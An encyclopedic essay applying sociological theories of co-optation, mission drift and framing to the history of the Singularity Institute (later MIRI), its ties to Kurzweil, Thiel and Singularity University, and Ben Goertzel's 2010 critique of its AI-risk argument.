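# Co-optation and mission drift in early AI risk organizations and their outreach

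## The organizations involved, and how sociologists recognise co-optation

From 2000 onwards, a few small organizations tried to persuade donors, researchers and the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. The best known was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence ("the Institute"), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded in 2000. Since January 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its early years, the Institute found much of its audience among people in commercial futurism, the business of selling optimistic forecasts of technological change through books, courses, conferences and investment.

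The word "singularity" did a lot to bring the two groups together, though they meant different things by it. Yudkowsky came to use it mainly for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve itself could quickly far exceed human intelligence, and everything afterwards would depend on that AI's goals. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used it for the eventual result of accelerating change, the idea that technology as a whole improves along predictable exponential curves. People who accepted Kurzweil's view could look forward to the predicted date, while those who accepted Yudkowsky's had to work out how to give the AI the right goals before the singularity arrived.

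Co-optation is a sociological term for what happens when a stronger party absorbs a challenger's people, language or programme and so avoids meeting the challenger's demands. For example, a small group with an awkward message might work beside a richer group with a more pleasant one, and over some years gain allies, a platform and paid staff while its message softens. This may have happened in early AI risk work. If so, the aim of making advanced AI safe underwent dilution, meaning that it got a smaller share of effort or a vaguer meaning. But the same contact could also have produced sharpening (a larger share of effort, or a more exact aim) or separation, where the two camps divide into distinct organizations. Separation can occur alongside either dilution or sharpening, and leaving may well help a group work out what it thinks.

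### Who was involved

The Institute stayed small. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded its start. It first aimed to speed up the development of AI, but within a few years it was warning about AI instead. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and began running the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference, in 2006. As late as 2011, its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

Kurzweil had made his name with reading machines for blind people and with electronic keyboards, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made him the most widely read author on the subject. In a 2009 TED talk he announced Singularity University, which he co-founded with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions. It is not an accredited university. It began as a non-profit with a ten-week summer programme on using technology to address large global problems. Its early backers included Nokia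 and Autodesk, and Google gave it $1.5 million a year for a time. It later became a for-profit company with executive courses, a start-up incubator and a consultancy.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, connected the two groups. He put money into the first Summit, and his association with the Institute gave it credibility in Silicon Valley that it could hardly have earned so quickly by publishing.

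Two other organizations were more academic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 and made existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, one of its main subjects. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others set up the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to fund research and to campaign.

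| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Institute |
| 2005 | The Institute moves to Silicon Valley; Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute; Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2006 | The Institute holds the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University |
| 2009 | Kurzweil announces Singularity University |
| 2012 | Singularity University buys the Summit |
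| 2013 | The Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | Tegmark, Tallinn and others found the Future of Life Institute |
| 2024 | MIRI announces a turn to policy and public communication; Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute |

None of these organizations was a social movement of the kind that marches and pickets. The sociology described below developed from studies of farm lobbies, unions, peace groups and neighbourhood activists, and parts of it fit the AI case badly.

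### Two ways of defining co-optation

Philip Selznick established co-optation as a term in sociology with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. He defined it as the process by which an organization absorbs new elements into its "leadership or policy-determining structure" to avert threats to its stability or existence. Congress had set up the Authority in 1933, under President Roosevelt's New Deal, to build dams and bring electricity to the rural South. Farm organizations there distrusted large federal projects, partly because they wanted to protect racial segregation. The Authority responded by giving them a part in planning and running its programmes, and described the arrangement as grass-roots democracy.

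Selznick distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, the newcomers get a visible position and share "the responsibility for power rather than power itself", so they have to defend decisions they did not really make. In informal co-optation, the organization yields actual influence to a group strong enough to demand it, and usually keeps quiet about doing so. The Authority did a good deal of this too. Selznick found that established farm interests shaped its agricultural policy in their favor, so much that it sided with them against other New Deal agencies. Co-optation may therefore change the absorbing organization as well as the weaker party, and a study that looks only at the weaker party can miss this.

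Selznick's definition is hard to apply to AI risk because it assumes that the stronger party is averting a threat. An organization working out of four apartments did not endanger Kurzweil's book sales or anyone's investments. The looser definition given earlier therefore leaves out motive. It covers any case in which the stronger party ends up with the challenger's people, words or programme without having to do what the challenger was asking for, even if nobody planned it.

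William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) judges groups only by their outcomes. Gamson took 53 American groups that had challenged some authority between 1800 and 1945 and coded each for two outcomes. The first was acceptance, which meant that the group's antagonist came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman by consulting it, negotiating with it, formally recognising it, or giving its people positions. The second was what he called new advantages, which meant that the people the group represented got what it was seeking for them. The grid shows the four possible combinations and the number of groups in each.

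| | Gains for the cause | No gains for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response (20) | Co-optation (5) |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption (6) | Collapse (22) |

Pre-emption, the least familiar of these, means that an authority grants the substance of a demand but refuses to deal with the people who made it, as when a government passes a reform but keeps jailing the reformers.

Co-optation, in which a group wins acceptance without gains, is the rarest outcome. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won gains. These figures are limited evidence, because groups strong enough to win recognition were probably strong enough to win other things too, and the yes-or-no coding hides cases where a group won only a little. Still, they count against the common assumption that dealing with the powerful routinely ends in capture.

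The grid needs two adjustments to be usable for AI risk. Gamson could ask whether workers got higher wages, but safe AI would benefit everyone, including people not yet born, and no one can poll them all. Intermediate gains have to be used instead: money for safety research, researchers who take up the problem, and above all changes in what AI developers do. A bigger budget for the Institute does not count by itself, because an organization can prosper without advancing its cause.

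The other adjustment is to specify who accepts the group, because the same group can be in a different cell with futurist conference-goers, wealthy donors and AI companies. If an AI company hires people from the safety world and adopts their vocabulary but builds what it would have built anyway, that is co-optation. It is pre-emption if the company adopts the tests they recommend but has no dealings with them.

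### How it happens over time

Gamson's grid records where a group ended up but not how it got there. Coy and Hedeen (2005), in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, describe that process in four stages, based on community mediation in the United States. In mediation, a neutral third person helps two parties in a dispute reach their own settlement. In the late 1970s activists began to offer it in neighbourhoods as an alternative to courts that they found expensive, slow and unresponsive to people's needs. Besides quick settlements, they valued social justice, volunteer work, training for residents and local control over how a community handles its disputes.

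The model begins with inception and engagement, when activists organize around a grievance and the established institution notices them and opens relations. In the mediation case, courts had too many small cases, while mediation centres had too few cases and not enough money. Referrals from judges solved both problems. At this point neither side had captured the other, and an activist who refused the referrals would have looked foolish.

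Appropriation comes next, when the institution takes over the movement's language and techniques. Courts started their own mediation programmes, but they used "mediation" to mean only a way to dispose of cases already on their lists. Residents who heard the word no longer had any reason to think of neighbours governing themselves.

The third stage, assimilation, changes who takes part in mediation and what it is for. Experienced mediators move into court programmes or depend on them for work, and many disputants now come on a judge's referral rather than by choice. Centres that depend on court referrals start to measure what courts measure, such as the share of cases settled and the hours of judges' time saved. Those measures leave out social justice and training for residents, so both receive less attention.

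The last stage is regulation and response. Courts and legislatures write rules for the practice, including who may mediate, and requiring professional credentials can shut out the volunteers who started it. Movement members then have to decide whether to comply, bargain, or start again somewhere outside the courts' reach.

Mediation has spread so successfully that it is now a routine part of how many American courts manage their cases. Some of the sharpest complaints about that success come from mediation specialists, who hold that judges and lawyers mean something else by the word. Coy and Hedeen therefore describe degrees and dimensions of co-optation. This improves on Gamson's yes-or-no classification because a movement can lose control of its vocabulary and keep its people, or the reverse.

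The model's obvious weakness is that it was derived from the one case it explains, and with hindsight a determined reader can find four stages in almost any partnership. It is useful mainly for deciding where to look first. On this account, the stronger party takes up the weaker party's terms well before anyone changes jobs, so its use of "Friendly AI" (the Institute's early name for an AI whose goals remain good for people as it grows more capable) or "AI safety" would be an early sign of co-optation.

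### Companies as the other party

Courts and governments deal with challengers partly because they need votes, or at least consent. A company instead answers to customers and owners, can negotiate in private, and can walk away. Alexa Trumpy's *Subject to Negotiation* (2008) adapts the idea of co-optation to corporate targets, defining it as a company's ability to bring a challenger's interests into line with its own goals. On that definition, a company's attempt at co-optation can fail or partly succeed, and the same negotiations can produce reform.

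One of the campaigns behind the argument is Greenpeace's against Coca-Cola. According to *Going Head to Head*, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Greenpeace launched a boycott in the summer of 2000, just before the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola was sponsoring. The company's dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Greenpeace Australia issued a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap with the words "Enjoy Climate Change". Before the Games opened, the company promised to stop buying such machines by the 2004 summer Olympics. By that year, Greenpeace was publicly supporting an industry initiative on refrigerants that included Coca-Cola.

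When a campaigner shares a stage with a former target, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the target reformed or the campaigner gave in. Here the refrigerators settle the question, because Coca-Cola's promise had a date and involved physical objects, so anyone could check whether the company had kept it. Many of the safety commitments AI companies have made are much harder to check, which makes co-optation both easier to carry out and easier to allege.

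### Contact that does not end in co-optation

Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, dispute the assumption, made in most writing on the subject, that a powerful party would always co-opt its critics if it could. They define co-opting as using apparently cooperative practices to absorb contenders without giving them any new advantages. They argue that absorbed contenders no longer look independent and so can no longer vouch for anyone. A powerful party that is short of legitimacy and wants to obtain some from an outside source therefore has reason to keep that source outside. They call the resulting arrangement mutually assured autonomy.

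President Lyndon Johnson's dealings with Martin Luther King Jr. are a good illustration. Johnson won 94 per cent of the Black vote in 1964. King pointed out that the five Southern states Johnson had lost were the ones where fewer than 40 per cent of Black residents had registered to vote. Both men wanted a voting rights law, for partly different reasons. In January 1965 Johnson urged King by telephone to find and publicise the most ridiculous example of discrimination at the registration office. King was about to lead marches in Selma, Alabama, but did not mention them because he knew Johnson disliked street protest. The cooperation worked because King could still embarrass the president. King later used the same standing to oppose Johnson over the Vietnam War.

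One comparison is Tamarod, the Egyptian youth campaign that mobilised against President Mohamed Morsi in 2013 and then backed General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's coup. When al-Sisi's government banned the April 6 Youth Movement, which had helped organize the 2011 uprising, and imprisoned its leaders, Tamarod publicly approved. By then it had little choice, because it had lost its credibility as a democratic force and had only the alliance left.

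These cases differ in whether the weaker party still criticises the stronger one when doing so harms the weaker party's interests. Friendliness is not a reliable sign of co-optation, since King and Johnson were on good terms for years. One objection to Holdo and Bengtsson is that a clever company might want a critic who only looks independent, because by their own argument the appearance of independence is what confers legitimacy. Criticism that harms the critic's own interests is a decent test because it is difficult to fake for long.

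### Losing the purpose without any outsider

An organization can also stray from its purpose without outside influence. Robert Michels described this in his 1911 study of European socialist parties, whose officials came to care more about preserving the party than about the revolution it was meant to bring about. In 1940, Robert Merton described office workers who had come to treat following the rules as the purpose of their job. Both are cases of goal displacement, in which maintaining the organization or its methods replaces the organization's purpose. Mission drift is the gradual shift of an organization's effort away from its stated purpose, whether or not an outsider causes it.

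People often use "drift" and "displacement" as synonyms, which is harmful because they leave different evidence. Suppose a charity exists to clean up a river. Its staff become convinced that climate change matters more and spend more of their time on it each year, though the charter is still about the river. This is drift without displacement, because the staff care about results as much as they ever did and would happily close the charity if that helped the climate.

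Suppose a society exists to educate the public about some danger and holds a yearly conference to do so. After ten years, the conference pays the staff's salaries. The staff choose speakers who fill seats, and they would be dismayed if another group educated the public better and for less money. The society has lost its purpose, but its accounts don't show this because every dollar still goes to public education. An observer would have to look at the staff's choices, such as which speaker they dropped and what they did when selling tickets conflicted with the message.

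Real cases are often harder to classify. The American foundation behind the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. A vaccine arrived in 1955, and in 1958 the foundation announced that it would work on birth defects. This was not drift, because the foundation changed its stated purpose openly and redirected its work to match. Whether it was displacement depends on whether the motive was to find more useful work for trained volunteers or to avoid closing. The Institute's early change of goal raises the same question. Leaving a founding purpose is not always a failure, since an organization can have a good reason to change its mind.

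### Frames, and how movements fit them to an audience

Much of the evidence about early AI risk consists of what people said in talks and books, so the concept of a frame is also useful. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that says what is wrong, what should be done and why people should act. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) describes these as the three core tasks of framing and reports that movements argue over each of them.

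Diagnosis means identifying the problem and who or what is to blame. American peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear war was the danger but fought bitterly over its cause. Some blamed runaway technology, while others blamed the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both of the superpowers. Remedy, which sociologists call prognostic framing, means proposing what to do. Opponents of the death penalty split between those who wanted to abolish it and lawyers who worked to save their clients one at a time. The third task, motive, is giving people a reason to act. Activists against nuclear weapons appealed to the severity and urgency of the threat, how much a person could achieve, and duty.

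Those appeals can work against each other. Benford and Snow report that the more the activists stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed they could make a difference, and that they compensated by appealing to duty. People who warn that AI might cause human extinction face a stronger form of this problem. Cheerful forecasts of abundance avoid it, which is one ordinary reason they draw bigger audiences.

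How people diagnose a problem also tends to limit the remedies they propose. A speaker who thinks the trouble with the world is that technology arrives too slowly will recommend building faster, while one who thinks the trouble is an AI with the wrong goals will argue that building faster makes it worse. Two speakers who agree about every date on a chart can therefore give an audience opposite advice.

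Frame alignment means linking a movement's frame to what its audience already believes. The term is older than AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and is unrelated to it. Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues identified four kinds of frame alignment in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986).

- **Bridging** links two frames that already agree but have no connection with each other. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this in the late 1980s when they joined their cause to those of peace, ecology and women's groups.
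- **Amplification** takes a value that the audience already holds and turns up the volume. "We Shall Overcome" is an example, and so is most of what fits on a banner.
- **Extension** adds concerns that were not originally the movement's own because possible supporters care about them. A peace group that takes up racism in order to reach Black residents is extending its frame.
- **Transformation** changes what people think a thing is. Campaigners against drunk driving persuaded Americans to see as a crime what many had regarded as bad luck.

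Snow and colleagues held that some form of frame alignment is necessary for anyone to take part in a movement. If every group that recruits has to adjust its message to its listeners, then the Institute's use of futurist language with futurists does not show that it was co-opted. Stronger evidence would be a change to the diagnosis or the remedy, such as a shift from "this could go terribly wrong" to "this is coming and it will be wonderful, with some risks to manage".

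Frame extension is the kind to watch. Benford and Snow cite studies in which it set off disputes inside movements about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. They also cite a study of American labour between 1866 and 1886 in which members extended the frame further than the leaders liked. A conference that grows from AI into life extension, brain research and space travel is also extending its frame, and sometimes the audience drives that change.

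Benford and Snow's review also covers what makes a frame believable, including the standing of the speaker. Peace groups had former members of the defence establishment, among them Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, speak at their rallies. An institute without professors or laboratories had good reason to do the same with a famous inventor. But when a group relies on someone else's standing, listeners also come away with that person's message. Money can matter more than credibility. According to one study discussed in the review, the American civil rights movement settled on its "rights" frame mainly because of who controlled the funding, who had influence with politicians and whom those politicians repressed. These factors mattered more than how well the frame suited the culture.

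### Signs of dilution, sharpening and separation

Five things leave a public record that an outsider can examine.

- **Share of spending.** Dilution appears as a falling share for work on the dangers of AI, and sharpening as a rising one. In a tiny organization one conference can swamp a year's accounts, so what matters is the cost after ticket sales and sponsorship. A Summit that paid for itself took staff time away from research but little money.
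- **Share of conference time.** Count the talks about making AI safe against the talks about everything else. Share and reach can move in opposite directions: two talks out of twenty in front of eight hundred people may do more for a cause than a full day in front of thirty.
- **Wording of the stated goal.** Mission statements and tax filings carry dates, which makes them convenient. A goal can grow vaguer ("a positive future with technology") or more exact ("AI systems whose goals stay stable as they modify themselves"). Words cost very little, so this sign should not outweigh money or people.
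- **Staffing.** Who joins, what they work on, and where they go next. A researcher who leaves for an AI company may be taking the aim into the place where it counts, or may be the third stage of Coy and Hedeen's model in person. The job title will not settle it; the work done there might.
- **Control of the name.** Whoever owns a name decides what the public hears under it. If both camps go on using one name, their messages mix. A sale or a change of name is the clearest sign of separation that exists, and it has a date. It leaves open which side gave up more.

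All five need a figure for comparison from before the alliance, or at least from early in it. A low share of conference time for AI safety in 2010 is weak evidence of co-optation unless the share was higher in 2006.

Whether an aim has drifted also depends on whose aim is being measured. MIRI could have become stricter about safety in the same years that the public stopped associating "the singularity" with danger. The aim would then have sharpened within MIRI while becoming diluted in the wider culture, perhaps from the same cause.

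Some findings would count against co-optation. The clearest would be a gain for the cause that the stronger party would not have granted anyway, such as money that went to safety research and had no other likely use, or a company's decision to delay a product because of a risk the challengers had described. If the Institute's goals changed before it had any dealings with Kurzweil or Thiel, neither man caused the change. Continued public criticism of an ally or donor would also be strong evidence, for the same reason that King's opposition to the war is. So would the Institute's influence on prominent futurists, if they took up its warning in their own books and talks and also acted on it.

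A group's departure from an alliance is weaker evidence against co-optation than it seems. A group can leave with its programme intact, or because the other side has already taken everything it wanted. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at how the group used its money and people over the following year or two.

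## How the Singularity Institute changed from hastening AI to warning about it

By MIRI's own account, the Institute was founded to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. This reverses the founding goal, but few people who worry about AI would want that goal back, which makes mission drift hard to judge in this case. The dates of the change also show whether rich and famous allies could have caused it.

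### The case for haste

Yudkowsky's early ideas took shape among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human physical and mental limits. The extropians were a Californian branch of transhumanism. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces them to the philosopher Max More, who moved to California from Britain in the 1980s. More and Tom Morrow launched a journal and an institute called Extropy, a name they chose as the opposite of entropy. Many transhumanists were libertarians, and from early on they feared regulation and organized religion as threats to technological progress.

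In November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, told the extropians' mailing list about his new web page, *Staring Into The Singularity*. It included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed the argument behind the slogan as he had held it in 1997. If life has no meaning, then all outcomes are worth the same and no choice can be a mistake, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is. They have failed to settle the question for 2,500 years, so it is probably too hard for them, and they should build a mind that can answer it. His answer to the objection that this mind might wipe out humanity was that either wiping out humanity is right or nothing is right, and neither would be a reason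 not to build it.

Yudkowsky's argument for haste depends on an assumption he did not notice, that whatever reasoning moves a powerful mind to act is what people mean by "right". But a mind could be extremely good at reaching goals that no person would endorse. Without the assumption, the argument supports extreme care instead.

He wrote this account eleven years later as a lesson in how to reason, and admitted that he distrusted his memory and found his old writings too painful to reread. But many of those writings survive, and they confirm that he wanted to hasten AI.

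Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, almost seven months before the Institute existed. He proposed to create a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is far more intelligent. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He believed a superhuman AI had to arrive before anyone could fight a nanotechnological war. Fear of extinction was therefore part of the project from the beginning, and AI was meant to prevent it.

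The plan began with a new programming language, Flare, and an open-source AI architecture. Companies would adopt the architecture because it made software cheaper to write, and an industry would grow up around it, as one had around Linux. That industry would supply most of the improvements needed for a seed AI. A non-profit "Singularity Institute" would collect donations and pay for the prototype. Yudkowsky hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money, since even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their funds from a few large donors.

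He also planned to give Internet tycoons and programmers the full message, and science-fiction fans and *Wired* readers a different one. He thought introductory material might need toning down to avoid causing panic. If governments tried to regulate AI, he planned for its developers to oppose or evade the rules, and to move the project to Australia or even China if necessary.

The Institute's founder had decided to court rich technologists six years before the first Summit, and at that point he wanted the same thing from AI as they did. This makes it hard to argue that Silicon Valley lured the Institute away from its principles.

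### From Friendly AI to danger

The Institute was founded on 27 July 2000. Its first tax return gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That seems to contradict MIRI's account of a group that wanted only to hasten AI. But American charities file each return after the year it covers, so the wording may date from 2001. An interest in Friendly AI also did not yet mean caution. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, says he began working full-time on the morality of AI while he still believed his old argument. Friendly AI was at first a contingency plan, according to a later summary of the essay. Having a fallback made it easier for him to admit, gradually, that he might need one.

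In September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete, explaining that a small private team might be able to write a seed AI without an industry behind it. He was still looking for the quickest route to the Singularity, and he said nothing there about danger from the AI itself.

By June 2001, Yudkowsky no longer assumed that intelligence alone guaranteed a good outcome. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether an AI would be benevolent or hostile, and treated the answer as something its designers would determine (Yudkowsky, 2001). The Institute still formally launched work on Flare the following month, so it was studying how to make AI safe while writing tools to build it. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

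In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that the more painful realisation came in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw how dangerous they had been. He came to regard everything he had written up to then as obsolete. In May 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to specify what a Friendly AI should aim at, which was roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

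The Institute took the warning to outside audiences in 2005. Its staff spoke about AI and existential risk at Stanford, at a life-extension conference and at the Terasem Foundation. Two of those three audiences were futurists. That year Yudkowsky also wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection that Bostrom co-edited, published in 2008. Thiel's first recorded support came later, in a matching fundraiser that opened on 20 December 2005, and the first Summit followed in May 2006. So neither Thiel nor the Summit can explain the turn to risk.

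MIRI dates the change to between 2000 and 2003. That is fair for Yudkowsky's opinions, although the public campaign took a couple of years longer.

This was what Snow and colleagues called frame transformation, because AI went from being the rescue to being the threat. Unusually, the group's own leader had to see things differently. The Institute's diagnosis of the danger changed completely, from nanotechnology to an AI with the wrong goals, but its motive hardly changed, since both versions appealed to the survival of everyone on Earth. The Institute had not yet asked everyone to stop and still intended to build a superhuman AI, but now it wanted to work out the AI's goals first.

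Goal displacement, in which an organization comes to exist for the sake of its methods, describes the change poorly, because by 2003 the Institute had given up its methods: the open-source plan, the AI industry and Flare. Calling the change "drift" makes sense only if the Institute should have stayed loyal to its founding goal. 2005 is a more useful starting point than 2000 for judging how the alliance with futurists affected the Institute.

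The purposes that the Institute stated on its tax returns, which Timelines collects, show what happened to the wording afterwards.

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying artificial general intelligence, and foster a research community for "Artificial General Intelligence and Safe and Friendly Artificial Intelligence" |
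| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community for "safe Artificial General Intelligence", and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice, and "as necessary" by building one with humane, stable goals |

Building the AI had been the Institute's entire purpose, but it became a last resort. The change mostly made the mission more precise, although "a positive impact" is vaguer than anything the Institute had promised before.

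### Three schools under one name

The Institute kept the word "singularity" while it was changing its mind about AI, and so did Kurzweil. On 30 September 2007, Yudkowsky tried to sort out the resulting confusion in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, which gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than people intuitively expect | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
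| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which creates a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky |

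Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, coined the term in its event-horizon sense. Good, also a mathematician, described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. The arithmetic of an intelligence explosion helps to show why. He set it out in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a later interview with the science journalist John Horgan. Suppose an improvement of size *d* makes an AI clever enough to find another of size *k* × *d*, which leads to one of size *k*² × *d*. The total gain is *d*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …). If *k* stays below 1, the total can never exceed *d*/(1 − *k*). With *k* at one half, all the later improvements together add only as much as the first one did. If *k* stays above 1, the total grows without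 limit. With *k* at 1.1, the improvement fifty rounds later is more than a hundred times the size of the first.

Kurzweil's curves show how fast technology improved while humans did the engineering. If machines take over the engineering, working at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, there is no reason for the old curve to continue. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That prediction contradicts both the idea of an intelligence explosion, which would make progress much faster, and the idea of an event horizon, beyond which such forecasts are impossible.

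Until such an AI arrives, though, someone can believe in both an exponential curve and a coming explosion, which made it easy for the Institute and Kurzweil to share a platform. But in the interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky denied that Moore's law could predict when AI would arrive. He said that AI is a software problem, and that nobody has a graph of progress towards software that can improve itself.

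The essay separated the schools by their claims about speed and predictability. None of those claims concerned whether the outcome would be good, an odd omission for an organization that now existed to warn people. A reader could accept every claim about an intelligence explosion and still look forward to one, as Yudkowsky had in 1996. The warning also depends on the premise that powerful minds do not have good goals by default. Yudkowsky did make that point to Horgan when he listed his differences from Kurzweil, saying it was false to tell people that they were on course for wonderful times. By then he had also stopped using the word "singularity" because it had acquired too many incompatible meanings.

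In 2007 there was already evidence that the public could not tell the schools apart. About 600 people had attended the second Summit three weeks before the essay. Reason (2007), a libertarian magazine, reported that the Institute wanted to make sure that any superhuman AI "spawned by exponentially accelerating information technology" would be friendly. That sentence combines Yudkowsky's goal with Kurzweil's theory. Yudkowsky complained in the essay about people mashing the schools into "Singularity paste", but his organization was partly to blame because it had used the word in its conference's name. The essay did not end the partnership, and Kurzweil was still an adviser to the Institute in 2010.

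### The builders who stayed

Some people inside the Institute still wanted to build AI soon. The most prominent was Ben Goertzel, a researcher whose company, Novamente, was working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. Timelines dates his appointment as the Institute's director of research to 2007. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente provided the initial funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's code. Google funded eleven interns to work on it that summer.

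Goertzel's title at the Institute overstated his role. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that he never directed any of the Institute's research apart from OpenCog, and that he took the title while the Institute was helping to fund that project. The relationship faded after Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as the Institute's head in early 2009. Goertzel gave up the title in 2010, after the Institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, but stayed on as an adviser.

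Giving someone a visible position without control over policy is close to what Selznick called formal co-optation, except that here the Institute did the absorbing. Goertzel thought the arrangement was ordinary for a small start-up, and he may well be right. He may also have influenced the Institute. It began to list AGI research alongside safe AI among its purposes in 2007, the year he arrived, and narrowed the phrase to "safe" AGI in 2010, the year he gave up the post. These dates are consistent with his having had an influence, but nobody has documented a connection.

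Goertzel published his essay on 29 October 2010, after commenters on his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. In it he criticized the "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design for provable safety will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI might do so but rejected the claim that it very probably would. He could not find the argument laid out clearly anywhere, so he assembled a version from conversations and online material and answered it premise by premise.

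- **A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.** Goertzel found this plausible but unproven, because great intelligence might tend to bring empathy with it.
- **Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for the real ones.** He disagreed. Values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he considered them fairly robust.
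- **An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people will have little hope of stopping it.** This could happen, he thought, but hardly before an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and the road to that level would be gradual.
- **Such an explosion will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.** He saw no way to estimate the odds until researchers had early systems to experiment on.

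He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on the current understanding of physics, which is revised from time to time. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

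He proposed instead to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and video-game characters, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and let humanity use the results to decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep watch over dangerous technology. He argued that delay would also harm people, because some were dying of diseases that AGI could help to cure.

The disagreement is mostly about the third premise. Goertzel's programme is sensible if an artificial toddler stays a toddler long enough to study. If it might quickly improve itself beyond human control, the experiment could itself cause the catastrophe. He reported that the Institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work for this reason. The industry later built early systems and studied them, more or less as he had recommended, and MIRI believes this will not solve alignment in time.

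Two things weaken the essay as evidence. Goertzel was answering his own reconstruction of the Institute's main argument, though the fact that a former research director had to reconstruct it suggests that the Institute had not set it out clearly in ten years of publications. He also listed Bostrom, along with Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson, among thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. Readers questioned the inclusion of Bostrom at the time, and it became harder to defend after he published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

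The episode suggests that the Institute sharpened its mission rather than being co-opted. The Institute had an AGI builder with a senior title and a funded project, but it gave up the project and stayed on friendly terms with him. Timelines records no comparable AGI project at the Institute in the next few years.

### Were there ever two parties?

The friendship survived partly because the two sides had much in common. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, opened a published debate, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, with a list of shared beliefs, including that technology can prevent involuntary death and that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines.

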